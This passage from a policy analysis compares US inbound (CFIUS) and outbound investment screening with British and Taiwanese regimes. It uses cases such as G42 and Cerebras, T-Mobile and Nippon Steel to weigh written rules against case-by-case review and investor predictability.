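Most of these conditions reduce the vulnerability or the consequences. Officials can't do much about a buyer's intentions, but they can make it harder for the buyer to act on them. Officials may not trust a promise from a buyer they think is hostile, so conditions are most useful when the threat is moderate or uncertain.

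The companies and the committee both have reasons to settle. The committee can refer the deal to the President, and few companies want a public order against them. Officials, meanwhile, have a deadline. If the terms are still in dispute when the investigation period is about to end, the companies can, with the committee's approval, withdraw their notice and file again. This gives both sides more time, although a company that doesn't want to wait may feel it has little choice.

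The figures for 2025 suggest that withdrawing and refiling a notice is a normal part of bargaining. CFIUS approved the withdrawal of 61 notices, and the parties later refiled 51 of them. In most of those cases, they withdrew to consider the proposed terms after officials told them that the deal posed a risk. In seven cases, the parties abandoned the deal because the committee could find no adequate conditions or because they refused the ones it offered.

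CFIUS still attaches conditions to only a minority of notices. According to Steptoe, the share was about 23 per cent in 2022 and 21 per cent in 2023, then 9 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025. The 2025 share represents 25 notices, and CFIUS cleared only 15 of them under a mitigation agreement. In several of the others, the buyer had already agreed to give up the deal, and the conditions protected the American business until the buyer did so.

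### The G42 and Cerebras case

Cerebras is a Californian company that makes unusually large chips for AI. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was an investor in Cerebras and by far its biggest customer. G42 was to buy another $335 million of shares by April 2025, which GovConWire reported would give it more than 5 per cent of the company. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of the sale.

Officials had reasons to look closely at G42 as a buyer. It used to have close ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei, and some members of Congress worried about its connections to China. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reports that G42 had to cut off Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States to get an earlier deal cleared, Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024.

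NBC Miami reported that Cerebras and G42 first notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares, then agreed that G42 would buy non-voting shares instead. They argued that this change put the deal outside the committee's jurisdiction, and in September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice.

Their argument had a legal basis, since a minority investor without a board seat, special access to technology or a role in decisions usually falls outside the 2018 law. But the request was still pending in March 2025, and Cerebras had put off selling shares to the public until the matter was settled. On 31 March Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

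That announcement doesn't reveal what persuaded the committee. The committee may have decided that non-voting shares were harmless, given weight to G42's break with Huawei, or obtained promises it couldn't disclose. The timing fits the February memorandum in which the White House welcomed passive investments "from all foreign persons" if the shares carried no vote, influence or access to private technology. That is suggestive at most, since the companies had changed the shares months before President Trump took office.

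The change to non-voting shares shows how a review can affect a deal before officials impose anything. The companies gave up rights that might have worried CFIUS, but the amendment doesn't indicate whether they were addressing the danger or just trying to escape the review.

Taking away G42's votes also left most of its relationship with Cerebras unchanged. Cerebras's *Risk Factors* (2026), part of the registration statement for its share offering, discloses that G42 provided 85 per cent of the company's revenue in 2024. G42's share fell to 24 per cent in 2025, but a related customer, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, provided another 62 per cent. A customer of that size can influence a supplier without owning any shares. A test that counts only votes and board seats would miss this influence, but officials reviewing the whole deal can at least ask about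 it.

Agencies other than CFIUS could also respond, because Cerebras needed export licences to send its machines to G42 and the university. Those licences require both the seller and the customer to follow strict security rules meant to prevent diversion or misuse. If officials mainly feared that the hardware would reach China through Abu Dhabi, the export licences addressed that risk more directly than any condition on the shares could.

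G42 had planned to buy more than 22 million non-voting shares in Cerebras, but it appears not to have held them at the end of March 2026. Cerebras reported in its May 2026 prospectus that it had only about 2 million non-voting shares outstanding at that point, and its list of holders with more than 5 per cent doesn't include G42. G42 may never have bought the shares, or there may be another explanation.

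The Cerebras prospectus also shows that non-voting shares are not necessarily a permanent safeguard, since each of the company's non-voting shares can be converted into an ordinary share with one vote. To address this, CFIUS can require an investor to obtain approval before increasing its ownership or rights. CFIUS used such terms in some cases in 2025.

### Whether the conditions hold

A condition is useful only if the company follows it after the deal closes and officials can detect violations. Treasury and at least one other agency share responsibility for monitoring each recent agreement. They read the company's reports and talk to its security officer and outside auditor. They sometimes also visit the company, where they may interview staff, inspect records and test whether locks and passwords keep unauthorized people out.

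For each violation of an agreement made since late December 2024, CFIUS can fine the violator up to $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the violator's stake in the American business, whichever is greatest. After a serious breach, the company can also lose its safe harbour, which allows the committee to reopen the case and the President to force a sale.

The best-known failure involved T-Mobile, the American phone company that Deutsche Telekom controls. It signed an agreement with CFIUS in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. According to the committee, in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and didn't report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, and in 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty. The monitoring allowed officials to establish a breach, but too late to prevent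 the harm.

CFIUS imposed five civil penalties in 2024, and its agencies made 79 site visits. In 2025 the agencies made 40 visits, and the committee disclosed no penalties. The law firm Wiley Rein's analysis of the figures, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), calls this a "less strident enforcement posture".

Visits may have fallen simply because lapses in government funding interrupted the committee's work three times in 2025, for more than 120 days in total, and its agencies were short of staff. Despite the lack of penalties, monitoring agencies did find violations, and CFIUS acknowledges in its annual report that "many instances of noncompliance do not result in a penalty". It often asks the company to fix the problem instead, which may be sensible if the breach was small and the company reported it. Outsiders can't check whether that was the case, because they don't know what the breaches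 were.

The ratio of visits to agreements is more worrying. There were 234 sets of conditions to monitor at the end of the year, so 40 visits could have covered at most about one in six. Some conditions probably don't need a visit every year, and auditors do some of the checking. But the company often chooses and pays the auditor, subject to the government's approval, so officials who rarely visit are relying on auditors with a financial tie to the company under review.

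The number of agreements in force also fell in 2025, when CFIUS entered into 15 new ones and ended 23. An agreement may end because the foreign owner has sold its shares or the sensitive contract has expired, so the fall doesn't by itself mean that protection is weaker. But if the committee ended some agreements mainly to save work, it may have given up safeguards that were part of the reason it cleared those deals.

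### The White House's objection to open-ended agreements

In the America First memorandum, the White House criticised how CFIUS had been using conditions. It promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements for investments from adversary countries. It said agreements in general should consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time, rather than "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations". The aims were to reduce uncertainty for investors and free officials to help investors from partner countries.

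If a company has to pay for auditors and file reports indefinitely, the conditions may cost it more than the foreign investment was worth. Each agreement also gives the government a permanent monitoring job. If the government adds new agreements every year and seldom ends old ones, it must either keep adding monitoring staff or give each agreement less attention. Officials also have the least reason to believe long-term promises when the buyer is from an adversary country.

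A single action can remove some risks and leave officials nothing to monitor afterward. For example, a buyer can sell a sensitive subsidiary before closing, or a company can delete a database it doesn't need.

The reply is that other risks last as long as the foreign ownership does. The radar chip designs will be just as valuable to a hostile buyer in year six, so an access barrier that expires after five years only makes the buyer wait. The start-up will also hire new engineers, move its files and develop new chips, so someone has to keep checking that the barrier works. If officials may use only terms that a company can fulfil once, they will have to block some deals that lasting conditions could have made safe, or clear them and accept the risk.

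The White House may be content to block more deals with Chinese buyers. The same memorandum calls for using CFIUS to restrict Chinese-linked investment in technology and other strategic sectors. Buyers from friendly countries are the harder cases, and the general preference for short, concrete terms applies to them too. In practice, CFIUS still imposes continuing obligations. The conditions it adopted in 2025 included annual reports, independent audits and government-approved security officers, although it set time limits for some promises, such as those to keep supplying the government.

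### The case for reviewing each deal

The main argument for committee review is that officials can consider facts that nobody thought to put in a rule. A list of dangerous technologies might cover AI chips, but it probably wouldn't mention a chip maker that gets 85 per cent of its revenue from one foreign customer with former ties to Huawei. Officials could write a rule about customer concentration after the Cerebras case, but it would catch many ordinary start-ups with one large foreign customer, and the next difficult deal would have some other unusual feature.

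Officials at CFIUS can also compare what the parties disclose with secret intelligence. An investor can search company registers and ask a buyer who its partners are, but it can't read intercepted messages or learn from a spy that an apparently independent fund takes instructions from a foreign ministry. CFIUS can use this intelligence and still protect its source, because it doesn't have to publish a rule or list that would reveal what the government knows.

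This makes it harder for the parties to defend themselves. Ralls, the Chinese-owned buyer in the 2012 wind farm case, challenged the President's order in court. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The ruling didn't entitle the company to see classified evidence, so a buyer may still lose a deal over an allegation it can't read or correct.

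Another advantage is that CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal, whereas a flat ban stops useful deals along with dangerous ones. The 15 notices that CFIUS cleared under agreements in 2025 may include investments that paid for factories or research while keeping sensitive work out of the investor's reach. It is unclear how many of these deals would have failed without conditions. The committee may have attached conditions to some that it would otherwise have cleared unchanged, in which case the negotiation only made them more expensive.

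President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review, and in June he allowed the purchase under a national security agreement that gave the government a special share with powers over some of the company's decisions. A system without negotiation could not have rescued the deal this way. But the buyer, the target and the steel mills were the same in June as in January. Because the changes were in the President and the terms on offer, critics of committee review can fairly ask how much of the outcome had to do with national security.

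Review before closing also prevents some harm that no penalty can repair. Once a buyer's engineers have studied a chip design, a court can order the buyer to sell its shares but can't make the engineers forget what they learned. CFIUS can hold back access and impose temporary protections while it investigates. A notification under the outbound rule usually arrives too late for such protections.

This benefit depends on the parties filing. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese-owned company based in Hong Kong, to sell Jupiter Systems, an American business it had bought in 2020. The committee had not reviewed the purchase before it closed. Forcing a sale after five years protects the country from future harm by Suirui but does little about anything the company had already learned.

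Senators Casey and Cornyn and Representative DeLauro wanted similar powers over American investment abroad. Conditions would be hard to enforce in China, but Microsoft's outbound investment in G42 suggests that they may be easier to enforce in some other countries. G42 accepted security terms and gave up a Chinese supplier because it wanted an American partner. A Chinese AI developer would find it much harder to make a comparable promise, since its government might not let it cut domestic ties or open its records to American officials. Case-by-case review of outbound deals therefore looks most promising for countries outside the outbound rule's current scope, where the United States has both concerns about a company and something to offer it.

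## Designs that combine rules with review, and the case for them

Supporters of a third position in the debate want written rules to settle the easy deals, by banning them or leaving them alone, and officials to judge only the deals that the rules can't settle. For example, a regulation can ban American funds from buying into Chinese companies that make missile guidance software, with little need for a committee to review each deal.

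CFIUS's figures give this idea some support. Of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, the committee approved about 70 per cent within the first 30 or 45 days and more than 90 per cent overall, according to a Treasury notice in the Federal Register (2026). Officials therefore spend much of their time on deals that turn out to be acceptable, but they find this out only by reviewing them. A quick clearance doesn't prove that a rule could have picked out the same deal in advance, especially if the fact that reassured officials was in an intelligence file.

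### Kilcrease's staged proposal

Four months before President Biden signed his order on investment in China, Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, presented a detailed plan for a mixed system to a congressional advisory commission. In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Kilcrease (2023) proposed four tools that the government would introduce in stages. They were meant to close the gap Congress left in 2018, when it tightened export controls but not the rules on outbound investment.

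Notification would come first because the government didn't know enough to do much else. Data on American investment in China were incomplete, particularly for venture capital, and officials often couldn't tell what a Chinese company was technically capable of. Kilcrease wanted the eventual restrictions to cover only "smart money", meaning investment that brings management skill or other help, since China could easily find plain capital elsewhere. But she doubted that officials could yet distinguish smart money from passive money, so she suggested that they collect reports on many kinds of deal and define the distinction later.

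The reporting duty would still have applied only to Chinese companies working on technology that the United States would control if an American company made it, plus some additions that Treasury would have to define in detail. She thought general-purpose AI models might justify one of those additions, because export controls are poorly suited to them.

Two other tools could start early because they needed no new information. One was a flat ban on investing in Chinese companies that make the kinds of military and space items covered by the American arms embargo on China. The other was a list of named companies. The United States already barred Americans from trading the public shares of certain Chinese military and surveillance firms, and Kilcrease proposed extending that ban to all types of investment and to more companies.

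Screening would come last, starting with semiconductors. Officials would assess each deal and negotiate conditions, much as CFIUS does. Kilcrease argued for waiting because reviews take far more staff time than notifications, so the government would have to build an office first. Information from the notifications would also help it decide which deals to screen. A loosely drawn screen can capture a large share of investment. She cited a Rhodium Group estimate that certain outbound proposals could have covered 43 per cent of American investment flows into China.

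Even the screening stage would have contained something close to a rule. Kilcrease suggested a "presumption of denial" for investments in Chinese companies making chips too advanced for an American firm to export to China. An investor in such a company would expect a refusal but could still try to change the officials' minds. The officials could consider factors that are hard to write into a definition, such as whether a fund from another country would supply the same money if the American one withdrew. If they cleared the deal, the investor would get a safe harbour.

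The weakness of this order is that risky deals can continue while the government learns. The early bans would have covered the clearest military cases, but investment in a Chinese AI laboratory with no known military customers would probably have fallen under the reporting stage, when officials could monitor deals but not block them.

There was also a risk that the last stage, screening, would never arrive, and so far it hasn't. Treasury's 2024 rule introduced notification, technical bans and restrictions on blacklisted companies all at once, without screening. The proposed 2026 rule moves further from Kilcrease's plan. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the rule would replace the tiered treatment of AI with a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. There would no longer be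 a class of AI deals that investors may make but must report.

In biotechnology, which the current rule doesn't cover, Treasury would skip the learning stage. In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Rhodium Group's analysts say they had expected Treasury to start with notifications, so that officials could learn about the risks, and to ban a few niche fields at most. Treasury instead proposed broad bans, mostly without technical limits. Kilcrease's sequence assumes that a government will tolerate some uncertainty while it gathers information. Treasury's proposal suggests that officials who are worried enough about a technology may prefer to ban first.

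### How officials' judgment enters the outbound system

The COINS Act nevertheless gives officials a small role in individual deals by requiring advisory opinions. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), an American investor will be able to ask Treasury whether a deal would count as a covered transaction in a prohibited technology, and Treasury can respond with confidential, non-binding feedback or with anonymised guidance to the public.

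Suppose a fund is considering a Chinese company whose image-recognition software might have been designed for the police. The fund's lawyer could describe the product to officials and ask whether the rule covers it. An answer would be most useful in cases like this, where the facts are known but the meaning of the rule is in doubt. It would help less if the lawyer didn't know who the customers were, since officials might not know either. And because the feedback doesn't bind Treasury, the fund would still lack the protection that a CFIUS clearance gives.

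Published guidance could help more people than private replies. If Treasury answered one fund's question publicly, with the names removed, many other funds could use the answer, and a vague phrase in the rule would gradually become more exact. How much this helps depends on how many questions Treasury takes. In their briefing *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues at Skadden expect the procedure to be "narrow and limited".

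Lists of companies also bring judgment into the system. To blacklist a company, officials must study its customers, owners and products, as a committee would. Once they publish the name, every investor can apply the result without studying the company themselves. The Investment Company Institute (2023), which represents investment funds, urged Treasury to use a government-issued list while the programme was still being planned. Treasury refused to publish a full list of covered companies, but the COINS Act now allows one. Egan and colleagues point out that investors couldn't rely on this list alone, because it would not be exhaustive.

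The proposed 2026 rule would add two lists to the blacklists that turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one: the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. The ban would apply even if only an affiliate or subsidiary of the Chinese company were listed. Since the proposal would ban AI deals anyway, the added lists would matter mainly for technologies that stay notifiable, such as less advanced chips.

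A list can account for things that a technical definition leaves out, such as the fact that only one of two Chinese companies making the same ordinary chip might sell it to the navy. But a listing applies to every deal with the company, including harmless ones. Officials also decide on a listing without considering a particular investment, and they can't use it to negotiate terms.

### How written rules enter CFIUS

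CFIUS has moved in the other direction, adding rules to its case-by-case review. Kilcrease thought voluntary filing had generally worked well, but the 2018 law made some filings mandatory so that officials would be sure to see certain deals. Where the duty to file depends on whether the buyer would need an export licence, the parties determine this themselves from the export control lists, much as an investor classifies a deal under the outbound rule. Officials use their judgment only after the parties file.

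This arrangement depends on the quality of the lists. Kilcrease gave the example of a Chinese venture fund that takes a minority stake in a promising American AI start-up. The committee has no power to review the stake if the start-up's technology isn't on an export control list and nothing else about the business brings it under the 2018 law. She proposed a small extra list of emerging technologies, for investment purposes only, that would apply to investors from a handful of high-risk countries.

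The Known Investor Program would use rules to help officials review safe cases faster. Treasury announced the plan in May 2025 and then ran a pilot with some of the foreign investors who file most often. In February 2026 it asked for public comments on draft criteria. Treasury expects to introduce the fast track in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

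Under the draft criteria in the Federal Register, an investor would qualify only if it had submitted at least three separate deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expected to submit another within 12 months. CFIUS would have to have cleared at least one of those three deals, or found that it couldn't decide on one from a short declaration. The investor would be ineligible if CFIUS had notified it or its parent in writing of a material misstatement or a material breach of conditions in the past five years. Neither could be on any of six American blacklists.

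Investors would decide for themselves whether they passed these tests, without advice from CFIUS. Investors who judged that they passed would fill in a long questionnaire and certify their answers. The committee could then study an investor's ownership and ties to adversary countries before there was a deal to review, so it would have less to learn when a filing came in.

Membership would not guarantee clearance. Officials would still assess every deal, which makes sense because an investor with a clean record can still try to buy something too sensitive to sell. The requirement for three recent filings is harder to defend as a measure of risk. A small Danish fund making its first American investment may be as harmless as a large one making its tenth, but it would have to use the ordinary process. The requirement makes more sense as a way to save work, since CFIUS gains little by studying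 an investor in advance if that investor never returns.

### Britain: a written definition, then a review

Britain's system divides the work this way. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company that does specified work in a sensitive field. Parliament approved 17 such fields, including AI. The buyer decides whether the company's work matches the written definition. If it does, the deal can't lawfully close until the government approves it, and a deal that closes without approval is void. Unlike CFIUS's rules, the duty also applies to domestic buyers.

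The AI definition has two steps. The first describes AI as technology that lets a device or software perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. This description covers a large part of the software industry. The second step limits the definition to companies that research AI, or develop or produce things that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

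The British definition has no compute threshold, so it can cover a small model that recognises faces but may not cover a much larger one that writes poetry. The definition can be broad because its only effect is to send a deal to officials. An American fund cannot make an investment that crosses the outbound rule's upper AI threshold, whereas a British buyer whose deal falls within the definition fills in a form and waits for a decision.

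Officials have 30 working days from accepting a notification to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. After a full assessment, a minister can clear the deal, attach conditions or block it. In the year to March 2025 the government received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals and made 17 final orders, according to its annual report on the Act. That is roughly one call-in for every 20 notifications and one final order for every 67.

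Those ratios can support either side. The government concentrated its detailed work on a few dozen deals, as a mixed system is meant to do. But more than a thousand buyers had to notify and wait so that officials could find those deals, which suggests that the written definitions sorted them only roughly. In July 2025 the government proposed changes to several of the definitions. For AI, one aim was to exempt companies that only use common AI tools from notifying. Officials who see a thousand filings a year can at least tell which parts of a definition produce useless filings.

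### Taiwan: approval for investment in China

Taiwan has reviewed its companies' investments in mainland China for decades. Its experience is relevant to the claim that case-by-case review is impractical for money going abroad, while Britain's is not, because Britain reviews investment in companies at home. Taiwan's law prohibits some investments and places the rest in a general category. Companies need permission from the Ministry of Economic Affairs for investments in the general category, except those of $1 million or less, which they can report afterwards.

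Taiwan applies both the written limits and individual approvals to chip factories in China. It has required its chip makers to keep the technology they use there at least a generation behind what they use at home. A company that meets this test still has to apply for approval. In 2016 the ministry approved a $3 billion plant in Nanjing for TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, after examining the project.

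The ministry approved 328 investments in mainland China in 2023, worth about $3 billion in total, down from a peak of about $14.6 billion in 2010. Rising Chinese wages and political tension could explain much of that fall, so it is weak evidence of how strict the reviewers were. The number of approvals is close to the 347 filings that CFIUS handled in 2025, so a government much smaller than the US government can evidently keep up with an outbound caseload of that size.

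Taiwan has been less successful at making companies seek approval before they invest. In 2022 Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, disclosed that a Chinese subsidiary had put about $800 million into Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip conglomerate. Foxconn had not obtained the ministry's approval. It later agreed to give up the stake, and in January 2023 the government fined it NT$10 million (about $330,000), less than 0.05 per cent of the investment. Under the American outbound rule, the maximum penalty for a prohibited deal of that size would be about $1.6 billion.

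In an older case, prosecutors charged the former chairman of United Microelectronics, another chip maker, over the company's help to a Chinese manufacturer, but the courts acquitted him. Much of that help was know-how and support, which are harder to police than share purchases.

Kilcrease cites a 2023 analysis by Chad Bown and Yilin Wang of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which found that Taiwanese investment, particularly in technology, was still going to mainland China despite strict controls. The controls may still be working, since an approval system is supposed to let acceptable deals through. Taiwan also has advantages the United States would lack. Its officials read the same language as the Chinese companies they investigate, and a few large manufacturers account for much of the sensitive technology. American reviewers would often need translators and would have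 to deal with thousands of venture funds.

### Paying for both

Critics of mixed systems can object that these systems impose the burdens of both rules and review. The investor pays a lawyer to classify the deal and then still has to wait for officials. The government has to keep its definitions up to date and also staff a committee. Once officials can make exceptions, companies have a reason to lobby for them, so a ban loses some of the firmness that made it attractive.

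Supporters can reply that most deals would incur only the first cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 deals a year need a decision, that classifying one costs $20,000, and that a full review costs the parties and the government $400,000 between them. If officials review every deal, the bill is $400 million. If investors classify all 1,000 and officials review the 100 that the rules leave open, it is:

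(1,000 × $20,000) + (100 × $400,000) = $60 million

More generally, if classifying a deal costs *c* and reviewing it costs *r*, the mixed system is cheaper than reviewing everything as long as officials review less than a share 1 − *c*/*r* of deals. With these figures the limit is 95 per cent, so even a crude sort that sends most deals to officials saves money.

The combined design compares less favorably with self-assessment alone, which would cost $20 million. The additional $40 million is justified only if it improves decisions on 100 deals enough to be worth the expense. Officials might achieve this by stopping a few dangerous investments that a definition would have missed, or by allowing some valuable ones that it would have banned. But they won't if they lack the information to tell dangerous investments from valuable ones or if, as often with Chinese companies, they have no conditions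 they can enforce.

Sorting also creates errors that reviewers never get to correct, as in Kilcrease's example of the unlisted AI start-up. Britain addresses this by letting ministers call in deals outside the 17 fields, generally for up to five years after closing. CFIUS can likewise open a case on many deals that the parties had no duty to file. As a result, a buyer whose deal falls outside the written definitions can't be completely sure of being left alone unless it files voluntarily and waits for an answer. By contrast, Treasury can't use the outbound rule to stop a deal that falls outside the written tests, however alarming officials find it.

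## Predictability: what each system lets the parties know, and when

Investors who ask for a predictable system may want to know the criteria before they negotiate a deal, how long an answer will take, or whether the government can reopen the matter later. The outbound rule gives them clearer criteria and a faster answer, but only CFIUS gives them an answer that binds the government. A company that plans to run a factory for 30 years has more reason to want a binding answer than a fund that closes deals in two weeks, which may care most about speed.

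### Knowing the criteria in advance

The US Treasury published its first outline of the outbound rule nearly 17 months before the final rule took effect. That gave funds time to train their staff and drop plans that the rule would ban.

By October 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury had published answers to more than 50 questions that investors still had. Some dealt with ordinary business situations that the rule's text doesn't settle. *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, describes one. When a listed company issues more shares, a bank often buys them first and resells them, which could look like an investment in the company. Treasury explained that the exception for public securities covers the bank's purchase if the new shares are interchangeable with those already trading.

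These answers help everyone who reads them, but anyone who signed a deal before the relevant answer appeared had to guess. They also have limited force. The U.S. Treasury Department describes them as general information and tells readers to consult the full rule about any particular deal.

Some important terms stayed vague. The US-China Business Council (2024) asked Treasury to clarify "develops", "designed" and "intended", and to publish technical criteria for deciding whether an AI system made a deal notifiable. The law firm Covington (2025) noted that the COINS Act did not address the ambiguities already in the rule.

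According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule also makes a deal notifiable if the Chinese company intends its AI for "the control of robotic systems". Rhodium Group notes that the rule doesn't define this phrase. Suppose a start-up sells a small language model, and a warehouse uses it to turn spoken orders into instructions for robotic forklifts. The deal is probably notifiable if the start-up advertises the model for this purpose, but probably not if the warehouse came up with the use on its own. Lawyers could disagree if the start-up never advertised the use but helped the warehouse set it up.

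That doubt usually matters little, because the fund can report the deal and go ahead. It matters much more if the start-up is on one of the government's blacklists, because a deal that would otherwise only need to be reported is then prohibited.

Companies that file with CFIUS know their own deal well, but they can't tell from the written law how much of a threat officials will see in the buyer. CFIUS doesn't publish its decisions, so companies can't look up how it treated a similar deal and must rely on what their lawyers have learned from other cases. Alex Mills, a trade specialist, calls the process a "black box" in the Atlantic Council's *Investment screening reform may stifle international investment in US*.

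Most companies can nevertheless guess the result, since the committee approves more than nine deals in ten. A Canadian pension fund buying into a hotel chain, for example, has little to worry about. Uncertainty is greatest for buyers with ties to China and for businesses with sensitive technology, including many AI companies.

### When the criteria change

Venture funds usually invest in a company several times as it grows, so they need to know what the rule will be in two or three years. The outbound rule gives them much less certainty about that.

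Suppose an American fund bought 15 per cent of a Chinese AI start-up in 2026, when the deal was only notifiable. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the proposed rule isn't retroactive, so the fund could keep its shares. But buying more in a later funding round would count as a new deal, which the proposal would prohibit.

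If the start-up then issued new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged company, the fund's stake would fall from 15 to 12 per cent. A second round of the same size would reduce it to 9.6 per cent. Some venture contracts also remove special rights from investors who don't join a later round. The fund could follow the law at every step and still be unable to protect the stake it bought.

Investors in Chinese drug developers face a bigger change, because the current rule doesn't cover biotechnology. According to WilmerHale, the proposal would prohibit investment in companies that use biological systems to produce pharmaceutical compounds, including vaccines. Egan and colleagues note that the COINS Act also lets Treasury add other sectors. Investors have less time to prepare than they had for the original rule, because the final regulations are due less than five months after the draft.

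CFIUS can change its approach with even less warning. The White House announced its new policy on foreign investors in February 2025 without publishing a draft for comment. But once the committee has cleared a foreign buyer to take control of an American business, that buyer can normally buy more of the same business without another review. This leaves the buyer better protected against a policy change than the American fund in Shanghai, although the fund gets more notice of one.

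### Knowing how long an answer takes

Under the outbound rule, the investor controls the timetable and can close without waiting for an official's decision. Its inquiries may still take weeks if the Chinese company is slow to answer.

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025: 207 notices and 140 declarations. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026), another law firm's briefing, compares the year with the two before it:

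| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations that CFIUS cleared within the 30-day assessment | 76% | 78% | 66% |
| Notices that went to investigation | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Notices that the parties withdrew and refiled | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Investigations that CFIUS extended | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Companies that chose the short-form declaration in 2025 because it had worked for most others in 2024 were less successful. CFIUS asked for a full notice after 36 of the 140 declarations. In another 11 cases it said it couldn't reach a conclusion, which, as Steptoe points out, left the parties without a safe harbour.

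For a notice, the main uncertainty is whether it will go to investigation. According to CFIUS, cases that closed in the first review took an average of 45.4 days in 2025, while those that closed in investigation took 82.8 days, with a median of 91. Ignoring withdrawals, the average for all notices would be roughly:

(0.45 × 45.4) + (0.55 × 82.8) ≈ 66 days

But few companies would wait 66 days. Most would wait either about six weeks or about three months, and they can't be sure which when they sign the deal. The law firm Fenwick, in a briefing also called *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, says that the committee generally uses all the time allowed for the first review and that its choice of cases to investigate is "unpredictable".

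Refiling can double the wait, since two full rounds of review and investigation take 180 days. Companies withdrew and refiled 51 notices, 37 of them within the same year, so the 207 notices represent no more than about 170 separate deals. Clifford Chance notes that a particular deal is therefore more likely to run into trouble than the percentages for notices suggest.

The official averages also leave out the more than 120 days when lapses in government funding stopped the clock. The first lapse lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the others, early in 2026, delayed some notices that companies had filed late in 2025. If CFIUS accepted a notice on 1 September 2025, the parties would have expected the first review to end in mid-October, but the 43-day lapse would have delayed the end to late November.

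The longest funding lapse, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but it stopped the deadlines for the whole committee. A company's deal could be on hold because one of nine voting members had lost some of its funding, even if that member had no particular interest in the case. An investor classifying its own deal under the outbound rule could have closed during any of these lapses.

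The lapses may have made 2025 an unusually bad year. Clifford Chance thinks they may partly explain the increases in refilings and extensions. They don't explain the uncertainty about investigations, since the committee investigated 56 per cent of notices over the ten years to 2025, almost the same share as in 2025 alone.

### Knowing that the answer is final

The investor gets a fast answer under the outbound rule, but that answer is only its own opinion. Treasury can disagree after the deal closes, and the emergency-powers law behind the current rule gives the government ten years to seek a penalty. Many venture funds are set up to last about ten years, so a fund could remain at risk of a penalty for most or all of its life. If it wants to sell its stake, it has no official clearance to show the buyer. Even the advisory opinions that Congress has ordered Treasury to provide won't bind the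 government.

Benchmark Capital, an American venture firm, invested in Manus AI, a Chinese start-up. Treasury opened a review of the investment in 2025, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq. Rhodium Group reports that Treasury struggled to justify the review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. That may have helped Benchmark, but the outbound rule gives an investor in its position no way to obtain a binding clearance, so even a weak case can remain unresolved for years.

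CFIUS offers much better protection to companies that file and obtain clearance. Only they get the safe harbour, which normally binds later Presidents as well as the current one. A cleared buyer can therefore spend money on a new factory without worrying that the next administration will object to its nationality.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for about $14.9 billion, including debt. Nippon Steel is from Japan, a close American ally, but the steelworkers' union opposed the sale, and U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, one of the most closely contested states in the 2024 presidential election. In March 2024, while the deal awaited a decision, President Biden said that U.S. Steel should remain in American hands. Donald Trump had already promised to block the sale if he won.

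The companies refiled their notice in September 2024, which moved the deadline past the election. In December the committee told Biden that its members couldn't agree on whether conditions would remove the risk. He prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025, and the companies sued, alleging that he had decided for political reasons.

President Trump ordered a new review in April. On 13 June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and they closed the deal five days later. CFIUS appears to refer to this case in its annual report, which mentions one agreement that followed a new review of a deal filed in 2024 and prohibited in 2025. The companies had waited 18 months from signing to closing, although the statutory stages for a notice total at most 120 days.

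The reversal shows that a presidential refusal may not be final. That helped Nippon Steel, and it gives other companies whose deals a President blocks a reason to wait for the next President. It also means that a rival bidder can't rely on a presidential order to end the contest. The reversal doesn't show that a safe harbour is worthless, because the committee hadn't cleared the deal when Biden blocked it.

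The case is stronger evidence about politics. Mills, writing before the June approval, thought the committee might have cleared the purchase on the facts. Two Presidents had taken public positions before they had the committee's final advice, and the companies couldn't have learned much about their chances by studying the statutory factors. The steel industry's place in an election mattered too, though outsiders can't tell how much weight either President gave it.

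Even now that it may own U.S. Steel, Nippon Steel can't be sure which business decisions officials will accept, because the approval came with a special share for the government. In September 2025, for example, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

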